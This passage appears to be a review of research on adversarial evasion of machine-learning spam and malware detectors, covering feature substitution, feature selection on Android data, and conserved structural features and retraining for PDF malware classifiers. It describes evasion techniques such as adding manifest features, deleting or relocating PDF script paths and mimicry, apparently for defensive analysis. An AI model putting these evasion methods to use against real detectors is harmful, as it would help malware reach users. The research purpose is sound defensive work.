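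Without an attack, each classifier's error is lowest at some number of features, and a designer would normally choose that number. Li and Vorobeychik report that the lowest error tended to occur with more features when the attacker was active. When much of the traffic was malicious, evasion could account for most of the test error. They therefore conclude that a filter facing attackers should use more features than a designer would choose from ordinary testing, even at some risk of overfitting.

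A reviewer of *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification* looked at the same graphs and doubted that the minimum moved at all in most cases. Li and Vorobeychik replied that many of the curves have a long flat stretch, that they had followed the common practice of taking the smallest number of features that reaches the minimum, and that they did not claim the shift was universal. The reply is fair, but the size of the shift then depends partly on that convention. On a flat curve, a designer who kept more features than necessary would do just as well without an attack and might already be close to the best number under attack.

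Another reviewer pointed out that letting the attacker substitute features raised the error only slightly compared with the ordinary cost model. The main experiments allowed changes of at most two letters. Li and Vorobeychik show that allowing up to three or four did much more damage to all four classifiers on the Enron data. But changing four letters can turn any four-letter word into any other, such as "free" into "meet", so the largest classes of equivalent words probably allow substitutions that would ruin the spammer's message. The experiments show that substitution can do great harm if equivalents are plentiful, but they don't measure how many usable equivalents a real spammer has.

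### Grouping equivalents and planning for the attack

Li and Vorobeychik's first remedy is to replace individual features with their equivalence classes. The filter in the example would have a single feature that is 1 if an email contains "money" or "cash". Both versions of the offer then give this feature the same value, so swapping the words doesn't help the spammer evade the filter. If the features are word counts, the filter adds up the counts in each class.

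This takes little computation and works with any classifier, but somebody has to define the classes in advance, and spammers can still use any equivalent that person misses. Grouping also discards evidence. Legitimate writers seldom type "m0ney", so the misspelling is a sign of spam, but a filter that treats it as "money" can't use that sign. In the tests, grouping often did significantly better on Enron emails than two existing methods designed for adversaries. It did relatively poorly on Ling-spam, where an ordinary SVM already had a fairly low error.

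Their second remedy treats training as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a choice and the others respond to it. The defender chooses the weights w of a linear filter, and each spammer then finds the best way around that filter. The defender looks for the weights that minimise

α Σ ℓ(−w·x) + (1 − α) Σ ℓ(w·F(x; w)) + μ Σ|wᵢ|

The first sum covers legitimate emails and the second covers spam. The loss ℓ is small when the filter puts an email safely on the correct side of the boundary, and α sets the relative importance of false alarms and missed spam. F(x; w) is the email that the sender of x would write in response to the filter, so the loss is high for weights that catch all the old spam but are easy to evade. The ℓ1 penalty in the last term means that a feature keeps a nonzero weight only if it reduces the loss enough, and part of that reduction can come from blocking a substitution.

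This problem can be solved directly only for tiny filters, because spammers could respond with any possible email, and 30 yes-or-no features already allow more than a billion. To simplify it, Li and Vorobeychik group the spam into 100 clusters and let one average spammer represent each cluster. They also start with only a few random attacks and find the best filter against those. They then work out how the spammers would respond to that filter, add the responses to the list of attacks and solve again, until no new attacks appear.

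They compared the result with an ordinary SVM and two versions of an earlier game-based method by Michael Brückner and Tobias Scheffer. In one set of tests, the attacker had a modification budget of 5 and could query the filter 5 times. In another, the attacker had a budget of 20 and 10 queries. The new method had the lowest error on all three collections. It also kept more features as the attacker's query budget grew, even though non-zero weights were still penalised. That supports the case for larger feature sets better than the disputed graphs do, because the optimisation could have produced a small set and did not.

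The tests still used the same model of the attacker as the training. Li and Vorobeychik later reported that the method scales only to dozens of features, so a defender who needs hundreds of words to cover the spammer's alternatives can't use it on all of them. They used iterative retraining instead, which they could run with thousands of features.

### Removing features from an Android detector

Android apps provide a separate test of whether classifiers that use fewer features are easier to evade. In *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification*, Grosse, Papernot and colleagues (2016) trained neural networks on DREBIN, a collection of 123,453 benign and 5,560 malicious apps. DREBIN has 545,333 yes-or-no features, but the average app has only 48 of them. Some come from the app's code, such as network addresses and calls to sensitive functions. The rest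 come from the manifest, a file that lists the app's components and the permissions it requests.

The attacker knows the network completely and may add up to 20 manifest features, but may not remove anything. At each step, the attacker adds the missing feature that would most raise the network's estimate that the app is benign. Each addition is one more line in the manifest and does not interfere with the code. The standard network, with two layers of 200 units, was about 98% accurate and missed about 7% of malware. The attack let roughly 62% of the malware that the network had previously detected evade it, with about 15 additions on average.

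Grosse and colleagues hoped that removing features would leave the attacker fewer options. They first tried simple rules, one of which kept only the 233,727 manifest features. Evasion rose to as much as 99%, because this rule discarded every feature the attacker could not change and kept the ones the attacker could add. Other rules removed the largest categories of features, or features that appeared in very few apps, and most of the resulting networks were also easier to evade. One exception, which kept 177,438 features, lowered the evasion rate by about 8%, but not consistently across networks.

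They then ranked features by mutual information (also called information gain) and kept the top 50 to 2,000. With fewer than 250 features, the networks classified apps badly even without an attack. With 250 to 1,600, the best networks still missed only 7% of malware, like the full network, but at least 70% of the attacks succeeded and the average number of additions fell to 12.5. With 1,700, the attack success rate fell back to about 60%, although networks with similar numbers of features gave very different results.

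The comparison with the full network is less clear than it looks. Malware made up half of each training batch in this test. Elsewhere in the paper, the full network trained with that proportion has an evasion rate of 69% and needs 13.5 additions, which is much closer to the figures for the reduced networks. Even with the same features, the evasion rate ranged from 35% to 84% depending on the network's shape and the share of malware in training.

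Grosse and colleagues found stronger evidence in a further test, where they reversed the ranking and kept many features that each carried little information. Without an attack, the error rates were generally comparable with those of the full network, but the attack succeeded 82% of the time on average. So a detector can perform equally well on ordinary test apps and be considerably easier to evade. Grosse and colleagues attribute the general pattern to each feature having more influence when there are fewer of them. That explanation fits the networks built on a few highly informative features better than it fits this one.

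Designers have kept cutting features anyway. Many later detectors keep only 10,000 DREBIN features, according to *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026). Across 224,965 Google Play apps, a list of that size covered a median of 28% of an app's feature strings. Such a list also can't include strings that first appear after training, and 85% of the distinct strings in the paper's test period had never occurred in the training year.

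Herzog and colleagues tested how much the missing strings matter. They built a neural network that turns the text of each feature into numbers, so it can handle strings that were not in its training data. One version received only the 10,000 selected strings, and another received all of them. They measured accuracy with F1, which combines the share of malware that the detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. They let the attackers add up to 100 fragments of code from benign apps and calculated each fragment's effect from its recorded features.

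| | 10,000 strings | All strings |
|---|---|---|
| F1 without an attack | 42.9% | 48.1% |
| Evasion, fragments chosen at random from those that add a visible feature | 63.7% | 54.1% |
| Evasion, random fragments kept only if the score drops | 86.4% | 71.0% |
| Evasion, full knowledge of the detector | 97.1% | 96.5% |

Using every string made the detector more accurate and harder for less informed attackers to evade, even though it more than doubled the number of distinct fragments they could usefully add. It made almost no difference to an attacker with full knowledge, so the detector was still not secure.

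To stop the strongest attacker, Herzog and colleagues had to change how the detector combines features, making it monotone so that adding a feature can never lower the malware score. None of their attacks then succeeded, but F1 fell from 48.1% to 38.4%. Using fewer features also makes it harder for a monotone detector to separate malware from benign apps. If a benign app contains every visible feature of a malicious one, the detector can't flag the malware without flagging the benign app too. Herzog and colleagues found this problem for 32% of malware when the detector used 10,000 strings, 14% when it used 100,000 and 3% when it used all of them.

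Monotonicity does not rule out cross-substitution. An attacker who replaces a suspicious string with an equivalent one removes one feature and adds another, and the removal can lower the score. Herzog and colleagues allowed only additions, and they describe removing features without breaking the malware as an open problem.

### When fewer features help

Other experiments favour small feature sets, mainly because they assume a different attack. elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, trained neural networks on 12 to 123 features to recognise malicious network traffic. Across about 2,200 configurations, attacks generally succeeded more often as the number of features grew beyond 30. With 30 features, the models still had an F1 score above 99% when they were not under attack.

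Their attacker may change every feature at once, but each only up to a small limit. An invented example shows why this reverses the result. Suppose detector A has 4 features weighted 3 each, detector B has 24 weighted 1 each, and both score a malicious input 5 points above the threshold.

- If the attacker changes whole features, each by 1 unit, A takes 2 changes to evade and B takes 6.
- If the attacker can shift every feature by 0.25, A's score falls by 4 × 3 × 0.25 = 3 points, so A still flags the input. B's score falls by 24 × 1 × 0.25 = 6 points, so the input gets through.

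B is three times as hard as the other detector to evade by editing words one at a time, but it is easier to evade with many small shifts. In general, a linear detector resists one-at-a-time edits if its few largest weights are small, and it resists many small shifts if the sum of all its weights is small. Adding features can therefore make a detector more resistant to single edits while leaving it more vulnerable to many small shifts.

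The first attack suits words and permissions, which are either present or absent. Small shifts suit measurements such as the length of a connection better, although real traffic must also obey network protocols. elShehaby and Matrawy let the attacker set features directly with full knowledge of the network, which they acknowledge is generous. Even under this attack, the smallest set was not always best. Several configurations were easier to evade with 12 features than with 30, possibly because each of the 12 had so much influence on the result.

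The same distinction helps explain why ranking by mutual information looked bad for Android apps but good in the experiments of Meymani and Razavi-Far, who shifted every feature by the same amount. In those experiments, the ranking reduced the loss of accuracy for four of the five classifiers at both attack strengths. The fifth, a random forest, did worse under the weaker attack.

The choice of robustness measure can also reverse a result. The attacker needed slightly fewer additions to evade the Android network with 1,600 features than the one with 545,333, but the 1,600-feature network would be several hundred times as robust by the relative measure of Bao and colleagues.

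The gains that Zhang and colleagues found with WAFS are compatible with the losses that Grosse and colleagues found. Zhang and colleagues compared detectors with the same number of features, chosen differently, while Grosse and colleagues replaced the full set with a smaller one chosen without considering the attacker's options. Which features a detector uses can matter far more than how many it uses. The 40 features that Gimenez and colleagues picked for being hard to change stopped more attacks than thousands of ordinary ones, while the 233,727 manifest features, all of which the attacker could change, stopped almost none.

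## PDF malware: finding conserved features automatically

Gimenez and colleagues picked their 40 features by judging what an attacker would find hard to change. For PDF malware, Tong and colleagues replaced that judgement with an automated experiment. A program removes one part of a malicious file, opens the rest and checks whether the attack still happens. If it doesn't, the feature that records the removed part may be conserved.

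### How a PDF becomes a list of features

A PDF consists of objects. An object can be a single value, such as a number or a piece of text, or a dictionary, which is a set of named entries that may lead to further objects. A PDF reader starts from a dictionary called the catalog. Its /Pages entry leads to the pages, and its /Metadata entry leads to information about the document. The optional /OpenAction entry specifies what the reader does when the file opens, such as jumping to a page or running a script. An action that runs a script has an /S entry, which gives the type of action, and a /JS entry, which holds the JavaScript code. A file can also keep scripts in a list under /Names/JavaScript.

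A structural path is the chain of names that leads from the catalog to an object. In a file that runs a script to show a greeting when it opens, /OpenAction/JS leads to the script and /Pages/Count leads to the number of pages. Objects can refer to each other in loops, as when a page refers to the list that contains it, so a program that followed every reference might never finish. Structure-based detectors therefore keep only the shortest path to each object.

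*Detection of Malicious PDF Files Based on Hierarchical Document Structure* (Šrndić and Laskov, 2013) describes the detector known as SL2013, which uses one feature per path, set to 1 if the file contains that path and 0 otherwise. Šrndić and Laskov found more than 9 million different paths in 658,763 files and kept the 6,087 that occurred in at least 1,000 files. They deliberately ignored whether a path was more common in malware, because they argued that selecting the most predictive paths would tie the detector to one dataset and make it easy for attackers to add features typical of benign files. In their main test, an SVM with an RBF kernel detected 99.9% of the malware and flagged 10 of about 90,000 benign files.

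Paths that begin with /OpenAction or /Names/JavaScript were among the strongest signs of a malicious file. Metadata was a strong sign of a benign file, because malware authors tend to leave it out to keep their files small. An attacker can add metadata without affecting the attack, but may disable it by removing the entry that launches the script.

Hidost, the successor to SL2013, merges similar paths into one feature. It uses at most 1,000 features, according to *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018). Both detectors parse files with a program called Poppler, so their performance is limited by how well Poppler parses them, as *Analyzing PDFs like Binaries* (2025) points out.

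PDFRate, described in *Malicious PDF Detection using Metadata and Structural Features* (Smutz and Stavrou, 2012), classifies PDFs by their metadata and structure. Most of its features are numbers rather than yes-or-no values. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) counts 202 of them, including the length of the author field, the number of times the keyword "endobj" appears and the total number of pixels in the images. A small edit can change many of these at once. *Automatically Evading Classifiers* (Xu, Qi and Evans, 2016) describes adding pages from a benign file to a malicious one, which raised the malicious file's font count from 0 to 70 and its object count from 11 to 230. The share of PDFRate's decision trees that classified the file as malicious fell from 99.8% to 43%, and the attack still worked.

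None of these detectors examines what a script does. According to *Digital Investigation of PDF Files* (2017), this means the same features can reveal attacks written in JavaScript or in ActionScript, the language of Flash, but an attacker can evade the detectors by giving a malicious file the objects of an ordinary one.

### Deleting parts of malware to see what it needs

For SL2013, the conserved features are the structural paths that an attacker cannot delete or replace with benign material without breaking the attack. Tong and colleagues borrowed the idea from epidemiology, where researchers design vaccines against the regions of a viral protein that stay the same as the virus mutates.

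Their procedure needs a supply of working malware and a sandbox, an isolated virtual machine that opens a file and records what it does. They used a sandbox program called Cuckoo and 40 malicious files. For each file, the procedure works as follows:

1. List the file's structural paths.
2. Delete the object at the end of one path, save the result as a new PDF and open it in the sandbox. If the sandbox still detects malicious behaviour, the path is not conserved. If it detects none, the path is a candidate. Repeat for every path, starting from the original file each time.
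3. For each candidate, put an object from a benign PDF in place of the original object and open the file again. If the malicious behaviour returns, the path is not conserved after all.

Deleting an object also deletes everything the PDF reader can reach only through it, so deleting /OpenAction removes /OpenAction/JS too. The procedure records these dependencies and uses them when it merges the results. They also explain why a conserved set contains entries that do nothing malicious themselves. If an attack needs /OpenAction/JS, deleting /OpenAction stops it.

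The replacement step is stricter than SL2013's features require. SL2013 records only whether a path exists, so replacing the object at the end of a path with a benign one leaves the feature at 1. The step can therefore reject a feature that an attacker could not set to 0. The remaining paths are those where the particular object matters, which brings the set closer to the malicious content.

Different files need different paths, so the procedure has to merge 40 answers into one list. It starts with every path that is conserved in at least one file. It then drops a path if

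N ≥ βC

where N is the number of files in which the path turned out to be dispensable and C is the number in which it was conserved. Files without the path don't count. Tong and colleagues set β to 3 because they would rather keep a feature that some files don't need than lose one that others do. Suppose all 40 files contain a path. If 11 need it and 29 don't, the path stays, because 29 is less than 33. If 10 need it and 30 don't, it goes, and every path that depends on it goes too.

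People made only the general choices, such as the malware, the sandbox and the value of β, and the experiment determined the paths, although *Analyzing PDFs like Binaries* describes the resulting features as the product of expert experience. The experiment also takes little computing time. Xu and colleagues could test about 1,000 files an hour on one desktop computer running 16 virtual machines. If each of the 40 files had 30 paths, the deletion step would need 1,200 tests and take a little over an hour.

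### The conserved sets

| Detector | All features | Conserved features | Which ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 6,087 | 8 | /Names, /Names/JavaScript, /Names/JavaScript/Names, /Names/JavaScript/Names/JS, /OpenAction, /OpenAction/JS, /OpenAction/S, /Pages |
| Hidost | Up to 1,000 | 7 | The same paths without /OpenAction/S |
| PDFRate, converted to yes-or-no features | 135 | 4 | Whether the file has any JavaScript keywords, JS keywords, pages, or page boxes in the category "other" |

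PDFRate's makers documented only 135 of its 202 features, and the open copy that researchers attack uses those.

An expert would probably have missed one distinction in the SL2013 list. /Names/JavaScript/Names/JS and /Names/JavaScript/Names/S always appear together in the training data, so no statistic computed from those files could distinguish them, but only the first is conserved. The second just labels the action as JavaScript, and the script still runs if an attacker deletes the label. Yet the corresponding label under /OpenAction is conserved. The labels' meanings don't explain this difference, which probably comes from how the PDF reader handles each location.

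Ordinary feature selection doesn't pick out the conserved features either. Tong and colleagues trained a linear SVM with an ℓ1 penalty and strengthened the penalty until the SVM selected as many features as there were conserved ones. Of the selected features, 3 of 8 were conserved for SL2013, 3 of 7 for Hidost and 1 of 4 for PDFRate. When they weakened the penalty enough to include every conserved feature, the SVM selected 510, 154 and 83 features, respectively.

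The conserved feature sets for the other two detectors come from SL2013's results. For Hidost, Tong and colleagues applied Hidost's own rules for merging paths. For PDFRate, they took each malicious file, deleted one of its conserved paths and noted which PDFRate features changed from 1 to 0. They then merged the results using the same rule as before. This method works only for yes-or-no features, and they left defining conservation for counts and measurements to later work.

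Removing a conserved feature must break the attack, but the PDFRate conversion shows only the converse, that the feature disappears when the attack breaks. The JavaScript keyword may fail this requirement, because Xu and colleagues found that the PDF reader they attacked runs scripts even without the keyword. The number of JavaScript keywords fell in 10,728 of their 16,985 successful attacks on PDFRate, though not necessarily to 0, which is what it would take to change the yes-or-no version of the feature. But if the PDF reader ignores the keyword, an attacker should be able to delete every copy and keep the script.

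### Why a conserved feature can be a poor detector

A conserved feature is one that malware needs, and benign files may need it too. For example, /Pages is conserved because the attack fails without it, but ordinary documents also have pages, so its presence is almost no evidence that a file is malicious.

Suppose a conserved feature occurs in all malware and in 5% of benign files. A detector that flags every file with the feature catches all the malware, and attackers cannot evade it by removing the feature, but its false-positive rate is 5%. On a network with 100,000 benign files and 100 malicious ones, it raises 5,100 alarms, of which only about 2% are real. Its AUC is still 0.975, which looks good. The detector has no useful threshold to adjust, because every file with the feature gets the same score. To bring the false-positive rate down to 1%, it would have to ignore four out of five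 files with the feature at random, and would then catch only 20% of the malware.

The defender could reduce false alarms by adding a feature that is not conserved. Suppose 90% of the malware contains no fonts, and only 10% of the benign files with the conserved feature contain none. Flagging files that have the conserved feature and no fonts catches 90% of the malware at a false-positive rate of 0.5%. But an attacker can evade this rule by adding a font.

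In Šrndić and Laskov's dataset of real PDFs, a tool called PJScan could extract directly embedded JavaScript from 30,157 of the 38,207 malicious files and 906 of the roughly 90,000 benign ones. Flagging every such file would have caught 79% of the malware at a false-positive rate of about 1%. When Šrndić and Laskov trained and tested SL2013's method on only these files, it missed 8 malicious ones and flagged 12 of the 906 benign ones. Since all the files contained scripts, the method must have relied heavily on other details of their structure, many of which are easy to fake.

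Tong and colleagues trained an SVM on only SL2013's 8 conserved features. They compared it with the full detector and with a linear SVM that used 8 features selected by the ℓ1 penalty. Their ordinary test set held 5,276 malicious and 4,459 benign files. They also attacked each detector with EvadeML, a program by Xu and colleagues that makes random changes to a malicious PDF and keeps the versions that still work and look more benign. They measured robustness as the share of 100 malicious files that EvadeML failed to get past the detector.

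| Detector | Features | AUC without an attack | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SL2013 | 6,087 | Above 99.9% | 16% |
| Linear SVM with an ℓ1 penalty | 8 | Above 99% | 20% |
| SVM with conserved features only | 8 | Just under 95% | 100% |

The two small detectors have 8 features each, so the number of features clearly did not cause the difference. But the conserved-only detector did relatively poorly at low false-positive rates.

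Part of the reason is that the 8 features allow at most 50 combinations. A path cannot exist without the path above it, so the four nested paths under /Names allow only 5 combinations, the three paths under /OpenAction allow 5, and /Pages allows 2. About half of the 50 combinations describe files without pages. Every file with the same combination gets the same score. If an interactive form and a piece of malware both launch a script from /OpenAction and have nothing under /Names, the detector has to flag both or neither.

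The perfect robustness score is also less impressive than it looks, because the procedure for finding conserved features tests some of the same changes that EvadeML makes. EvadeML deletes objects, swaps them for benign ones or inserts benign ones, and the procedure tests deletions and swaps. Tong and colleagues describe the result as true essentially by construction. It isn't quite guaranteed, because an attacker can also add a conserved path that the file lacked. With a curved boundary, that could in principle lower the classifier's score, but none of the 100 attacks succeeded that way. Tong and colleagues mainly use the conserved set to constrain retraining, which avoids most of the loss of accuracy.

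### What the sandbox can see

Whether a path counts as conserved depends on how the sandbox identifies an attack. Tong and colleagues took their malware from the collection that Xu and colleagues assembled for EvadeML, and used the same sandbox program, Cuckoo. EvadeML used Cuckoo to open each file in Adobe Reader 8.1.1 on Windows XP and checked only its network behaviour, such as the web addresses it requested. The sandbox had no real internet connection, so a simulated network answered the malware's requests with broken programs.

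This test can be wrong in both directions. If an edited file still contacts its server but can no longer install what it downloads, the sandbox records a working attack, and a path the attacker needs looks dispensable. A path can also look necessary because the malware failed by chance. When Xu and colleagues ran each unedited file ten times, the file's most common network signature appeared in 95% of runs on average, but in only half for the least reliable file. Repeating each test would reduce this error. The merging rule also helps when many files contain the path, since one mistaken result is easily outvoted, but it gives no protection when only one or two files do.

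Which features are conserved also depends on the PDF reader. Suppose a newer version of a reader refused to run any script that lacked the JavaScript label. The label would then be conserved for attacks on the new version but not the old one. If a company's staff used both, an attacker could delete the label and still infect those using the old version. The company should therefore rely only on features that are conserved for every reader its staff use, which may be fewer than those conserved for any single reader.

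A conserved feature also doesn't help if the detector misreads the file. Some malware authors deliberately write malformed PDFs that Adobe Reader accepts but other programs parse incorrectly. Xu and colleagues had to loosen their parser's rules to process enough samples. If Adobe Reader finds the script at /OpenAction/JS and the detector's parser doesn't, the feature is 0 and the attack still works. The deletion experiment can't reveal this problem because it starts by parsing the file and saving a clean copy.

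### Which malware went into the sandbox

Xu and colleagues began with 10,980 malicious PDFs and ended with 500. The largest loss came in the sandbox. An analysis of the code had found network calls in 9,688 of the files, but only 1,414 did anything malicious on the network when Cuckoo opened them. The simulated network was imperfect, and some of the malware may have detected the sandbox and done nothing malicious. Xu and colleagues reasonably say that the loss matters little for testing whether evasion is possible, because malware authors can set up a test that suits their own attack. It matters more for finding conserved features, because malware that never acts in the sandbox contributes nothing to the result.

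Xu and colleagues also dropped files that the detectors already missed. PDFRate caught 1,378 of the 1,384 samples left at that stage, but SL2013, which they call Hidost, caught only 502. Tong and colleagues later found an error in the way EvadeML extracted features, so 502 may be too low. The filter makes sense for an attack experiment, because a file that already evades detection needs no disguise, but it biases a search for conserved features. SL2013 had detected every file they kept. The filter removed malware that worked without the usual signs, which was the most likely to show that those signs are unnecessary.

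Of the 500 files, 333 exploit one flaw in Adobe Reader and 167 exploit another. The 40 files used to find the conserved features and the 100 used to test the conserved-only detector come from this collection. The robustness score of 100% therefore shows that the features carry over to other files that use the same two flaws, which is a much easier test than detecting a different kind of attack.

### Changing several parts at once

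The procedure deletes or replaces one path at a time, so it can miss paths that serve as backups for each other. Suppose a malicious file launches the same script from both /OpenAction and /Names/JavaScript. Deleting either one leaves the other to launch the script, so the procedure marks both as dispensable, even though the attack needs at least one. Something similar may explain one of the attacks that Xu and colleagues found. In one or two files, deleting /Names was enough to evade SL2013 with the attack intact, although /Names is on the conserved list. Those files must have launched their attack from somewhere else. The merging rule kept /Names because enough other files needed it.

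The opposite error, labeling a feature as conserved when an attacker can do without it, is more useful to an attacker. If a file launches its script only from /OpenAction, deleting that entry or replacing it with a benign object stops the attack, so the procedure labels /OpenAction as conserved. But the attacker can first copy the script to /Names/JavaScript and then delete /OpenAction, a substitution like swapping "money" for "cash". The procedure doesn't test this substitution because it takes replacement objects only from benign files, not from the malware itself. EvadeML has the same limitation.

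An attacker gains little by moving a script between these two places if the detector checks both, but would gain more by moving it outside the conserved set. Šrndić and Laskov warn that JavaScript can hide in locations that the PDF standard doesn't mention, and that a short script can assemble a longer one from pieces of text scattered through the file. The short script still has to start somewhere in the file, but that location may not be in the conserved set.

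Testing deletions in pairs would reveal simple backups. With 30 paths per file, there are 435 pairs, so 40 files would need 17,400 tests and about 17 hours on the desktop computer that Xu and colleagues used. Triples would take nearly a week, and testing every combination would take over a billion tests per file. Even then, deletions alone would not find the trick of copying the script first. The procedure would also need a list of the ways malware can start, so it would still depend on some of the expert judgement it was meant to replace.

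### A new kind of exploit

The conserved set contains only features that past attacks needed. Four of the eight SL2013 features directly involve JavaScript, and most of the others lead to a script or describe how to run it. A malicious PDF that carried its attack in an embedded Flash file might have none of these. A detector that used only the conserved features would then be unable to distinguish it from a plain document with pages and no scripts.

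This kind of change does happen. When Šrndić and Laskov tested SL2013 on malware collected two months after its training data, its detection rate fell from 99.9% to 95.3%. In a ten-week test, they retrained it weekly on the previous four weeks of files. It detected more malware than the best antivirus product in seven of those weeks and less in two, because of bursts of novel files. In the *Hidost* experiments, the features were also selected again before each weekly training. A conserved set would need similar updating, because it can't include a path that is missing from the detector's feature list, even if an attack depends on that path.

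Adding the new malware to the old collection and running the procedure again may not be enough. Malicious code can also start from a form in Adobe's XFA format, and /AcroForm/XFA was among the paths that Šrndić and Laskov found most typical of malware. Its parent, /AcroForm, leads to a document's forms. EvadeML deleted /AcroForm from some of the malware that Xu and colleagues collected without stopping the attack, so those files contained forms that the attack didn't need.

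Suppose 30 of the 40 old files contain such a form, and the defender adds 10 new files that launch their attack through XFA. /AcroForm is then dispensable in 30 files and conserved in 10, so the merging rule drops it. The rule also drops everything that depends on /AcroForm, including /AcroForm/XFA, even though every file that has an XFA form needs it. The defender could avoid this by keeping a separate conserved set for each kind of exploit. But that requires someone to recognise a new kind of exploit and collect samples that work in the sandbox. Until then, the old set offers no protection against it.

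## PDF malware: how conserved features held against attacks on real files

A detector that used only SL2013's eight conserved features resisted every EvadeML attack but raised too many false alarms. Tong and colleagues therefore trained the detector on all its features and used the conserved ones to restrict a simulated attacker during training. They then tested the trained detectors against several kinds of attack, including some that the training had not covered.

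### Retraining against a simulated attacker

Tong and colleagues used iterative retraining, starting each round of attacks from malicious files in the training data. They stopped when an attack produced nothing new or after a fixed number of rounds. The method works with any learning algorithm and any attack, on real files or in feature space. The researchers knew of no other general way to make an SVM with a curved boundary robust.

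Their feature-space attacker starts from the vector x_M of a malicious file and looks for the vector x that minimises

f(x) + λ Σ(xᵢ − x_Mᵢ)²

Here f is the detector's score, which is positive for files it classifies as malicious, and λ is the penalty for each change. With yes-or-no features, each squared difference is 0 or 1, so the sum counts the features the attacker has changed. At λ = 0.05, the attacker changes a feature only if that lowers the score by more than 0.05. At λ = 0.005, a drop of 0.006 is enough, so the attacker changes more features. This attacker keeps going past the detection threshold as long as each change lowers the score by more than λ, whereas the attacker in WAFS looks for the smallest change that evades the detector.

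To find a good x, the search picks features in random order and changes each one if that lowers the total. When no single change helps, it starts again from several other random points in case one leads to a lower total.

Keeping the conserved features fixed in these attacks changes what the detector learns when it is retrained on them. Suppose a detector adds 3 points for a script that runs when the file opens, subtracts 1 each for metadata, fonts and bookmarks, and flags any file that scores above 0. A malicious file with only the script scores 3. An unconstrained attacker removes the script and adds the other three features, which lowers the score to −3. From this file, the detector learns to flag files with metadata, fonts, bookmarks and no script, which describes ordinary documents. A constrained attacker has to keep the script and can only lower the score to 0. That still evades the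 detector, but after retraining it learns that a script is suspicious even in a file that otherwise looks normal.

### Results against EvadeML

Xu and colleagues built EvadeML, a genetic search that randomly alters many copies of a malicious PDF, keeps the most promising ones and alters them again. It stops when a working copy gets past the detector or after a set number of generations. It also saves sequences of changes that worked on one file and tries them on others. The attacker can see the detector's scores but doesn't need to know how the detector works. Xu and colleagues point out that an expert could make changes that a random search would never find, so withstanding EvadeML doesn't prove that a detector is robust.

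The obvious defence against EvadeML is to retrain with EvadeML itself, and Tong and colleagues used this as their benchmark. It requires a lot of computing. With 40 training files, 20 generations and 48 copies per generation, one round could take up to 38,400 sandbox tests, or about 38 hours on the desktop computer that Xu and colleagues used. SL2013 needed ten rounds. The feature-space attack needs a sandbox only for the one-off search for conserved features.

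Tong and colleagues then ran EvadeML against every detector, using 100 malicious files kept out of training. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of those files that EvadeML failed to get past the detector, and the second is the AUC on ordinary test files.

| Detector | No retraining | Feature-space retraining | Feature-space retraining, conserved features fixed | Retraining with EvadeML |
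|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16%; above 99.9% | 62%; above 99% | 87%; above 99.9% | 96%; above 99.9% |
| Hidost | 2%; above 99.9% | 70%; above 99% | 100%; about 99.8% | 98%; above 99.9% |
| PDFRate with counts and measurements | 2%; above 99.9% | 100%; just under 99% | Not defined | 96%; above 99.99% |
| PDFRate with yes-or-no features | 100%; above 99.9% | 100%; about 99.9% | 100%; above 99.9% | Not needed |

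For SL2013 and Hidost, holding the conserved features fixed during retraining made the detector both more robust and more accurate than ordinary feature-space retraining did. Defences usually improve one but worsen the other. The invented example suggests that this one improved both because the constraint replaces training examples that look like harmless documents with ones that resemble real evasive malware.

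The small differences in AUC matter because they are concentrated at low false-positive rates. After unconstrained retraining, Hidost detected much less malware at false-positive rates below 1%. Even with the constraint, SL2013 and Hidost did slightly worse than the original detectors when very few false alarms were allowed. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* reports that an earlier attempt to retrain on evasive PDFs from the same malware archive raised the false-positive rate to as much as 85%.

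### Why PDFRate behaved differently

Feature-space retraining was enough for PDFRate, which uses content-based features, but not for SL2013 and Hidost, which use structure-based ones. Tong and colleagues conclude that the kind of features matters a great deal, but they did not test why. One clue is that converting PDFRate's features to yes-or-no values raised its robustness from 2% to 100% without any retraining.

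When Xu and colleagues added benign pages to a malicious file, they also brought in 70 fonts. In the converted detector, those fonts would change only one feature, from 0 to 1, and the extra objects would have no effect because the object count was already above 0. An attacker can therefore add a lot of content and hardly affect the features.

SL2013 and Hidost also use yes-or-no features, but many more of them. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* used Hidost's method to extract 3,514 paths, and found that inserting content under /Pages alone could switch on as many as 1,195. PDFRate has only 135 features. An attacker who pastes in part of a benign document can therefore probably move a structure-based detector's score much further than PDFRate's. If that is the reason, PDFRate improved more from the choice of coarser features than from the training method.

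### Does the exact list of conserved features matter?

Tong and colleagues also tried fixing only the conserved features that involve JavaScript, the ones an expert would naturally pick. SL2013's robustness rose from 87% with the full list to 100%. Hidost's fell from 100% to 53%, below the 70% it had with nothing fixed. The full list, which was generated automatically, was therefore much better for Hidost and worse for SL2013, although the two detectors use nearly the same paths. Tong and colleagues call their evidence on this point mixed and leave open how much small changes to the list matter, so a defender can't assume that a slightly different list would work as well.

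They also tested whether the conserved features do little more than detect JavaScript in a PDF. A detector that checked only for JavaScript also resisted EvadeML. It flagged 4% of benign files and missed 14% of the malware. The detector with all eight conserved features, adjusted to flag the same share of benign files, missed 11%, so the other features helped a little.

### Attacks that were not used in training

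EvadeML inserts, deletes and replaces objects, so a detector that resists it might also resist simpler attacks. Tong and colleagues tested this with attacks that work on different principles.

MalGAN uses a neural network to learn which features to add to malware, and it never removes any. Detectors retrained with EvadeML had 0% robustness to this attack in most cases, while those retrained in feature space with conserved features fixed had 100% in every case. Tong and colleagues did not build PDFs from the altered feature vectors, but the attack is plausible because adding objects to a PDF is easy.

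Mimicry makes a malicious file resemble a benign one. Tong and colleagues strengthened it by imitating the 30 files that the detector scored as most benign and discarding any resulting file that no longer worked. The attack applies only to PDFRate. It got most files past the count-based version of PDFRate that they had retrained with EvadeML, but feature-space retraining defended well against it.

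Reverse mimicry inserts a malicious script into a benign PDF. Of 500 such files from earlier research, 376 behaved maliciously in the sandbox. These evaded most of the detectors retrained with EvadeML. A substantial share also evaded the detectors that used only conserved features, because the scripts were at paths that SL2013 and Hidost don't record. Retraining with the conserved features held fixed did better, by nearly 20 percentage points for Hidost.

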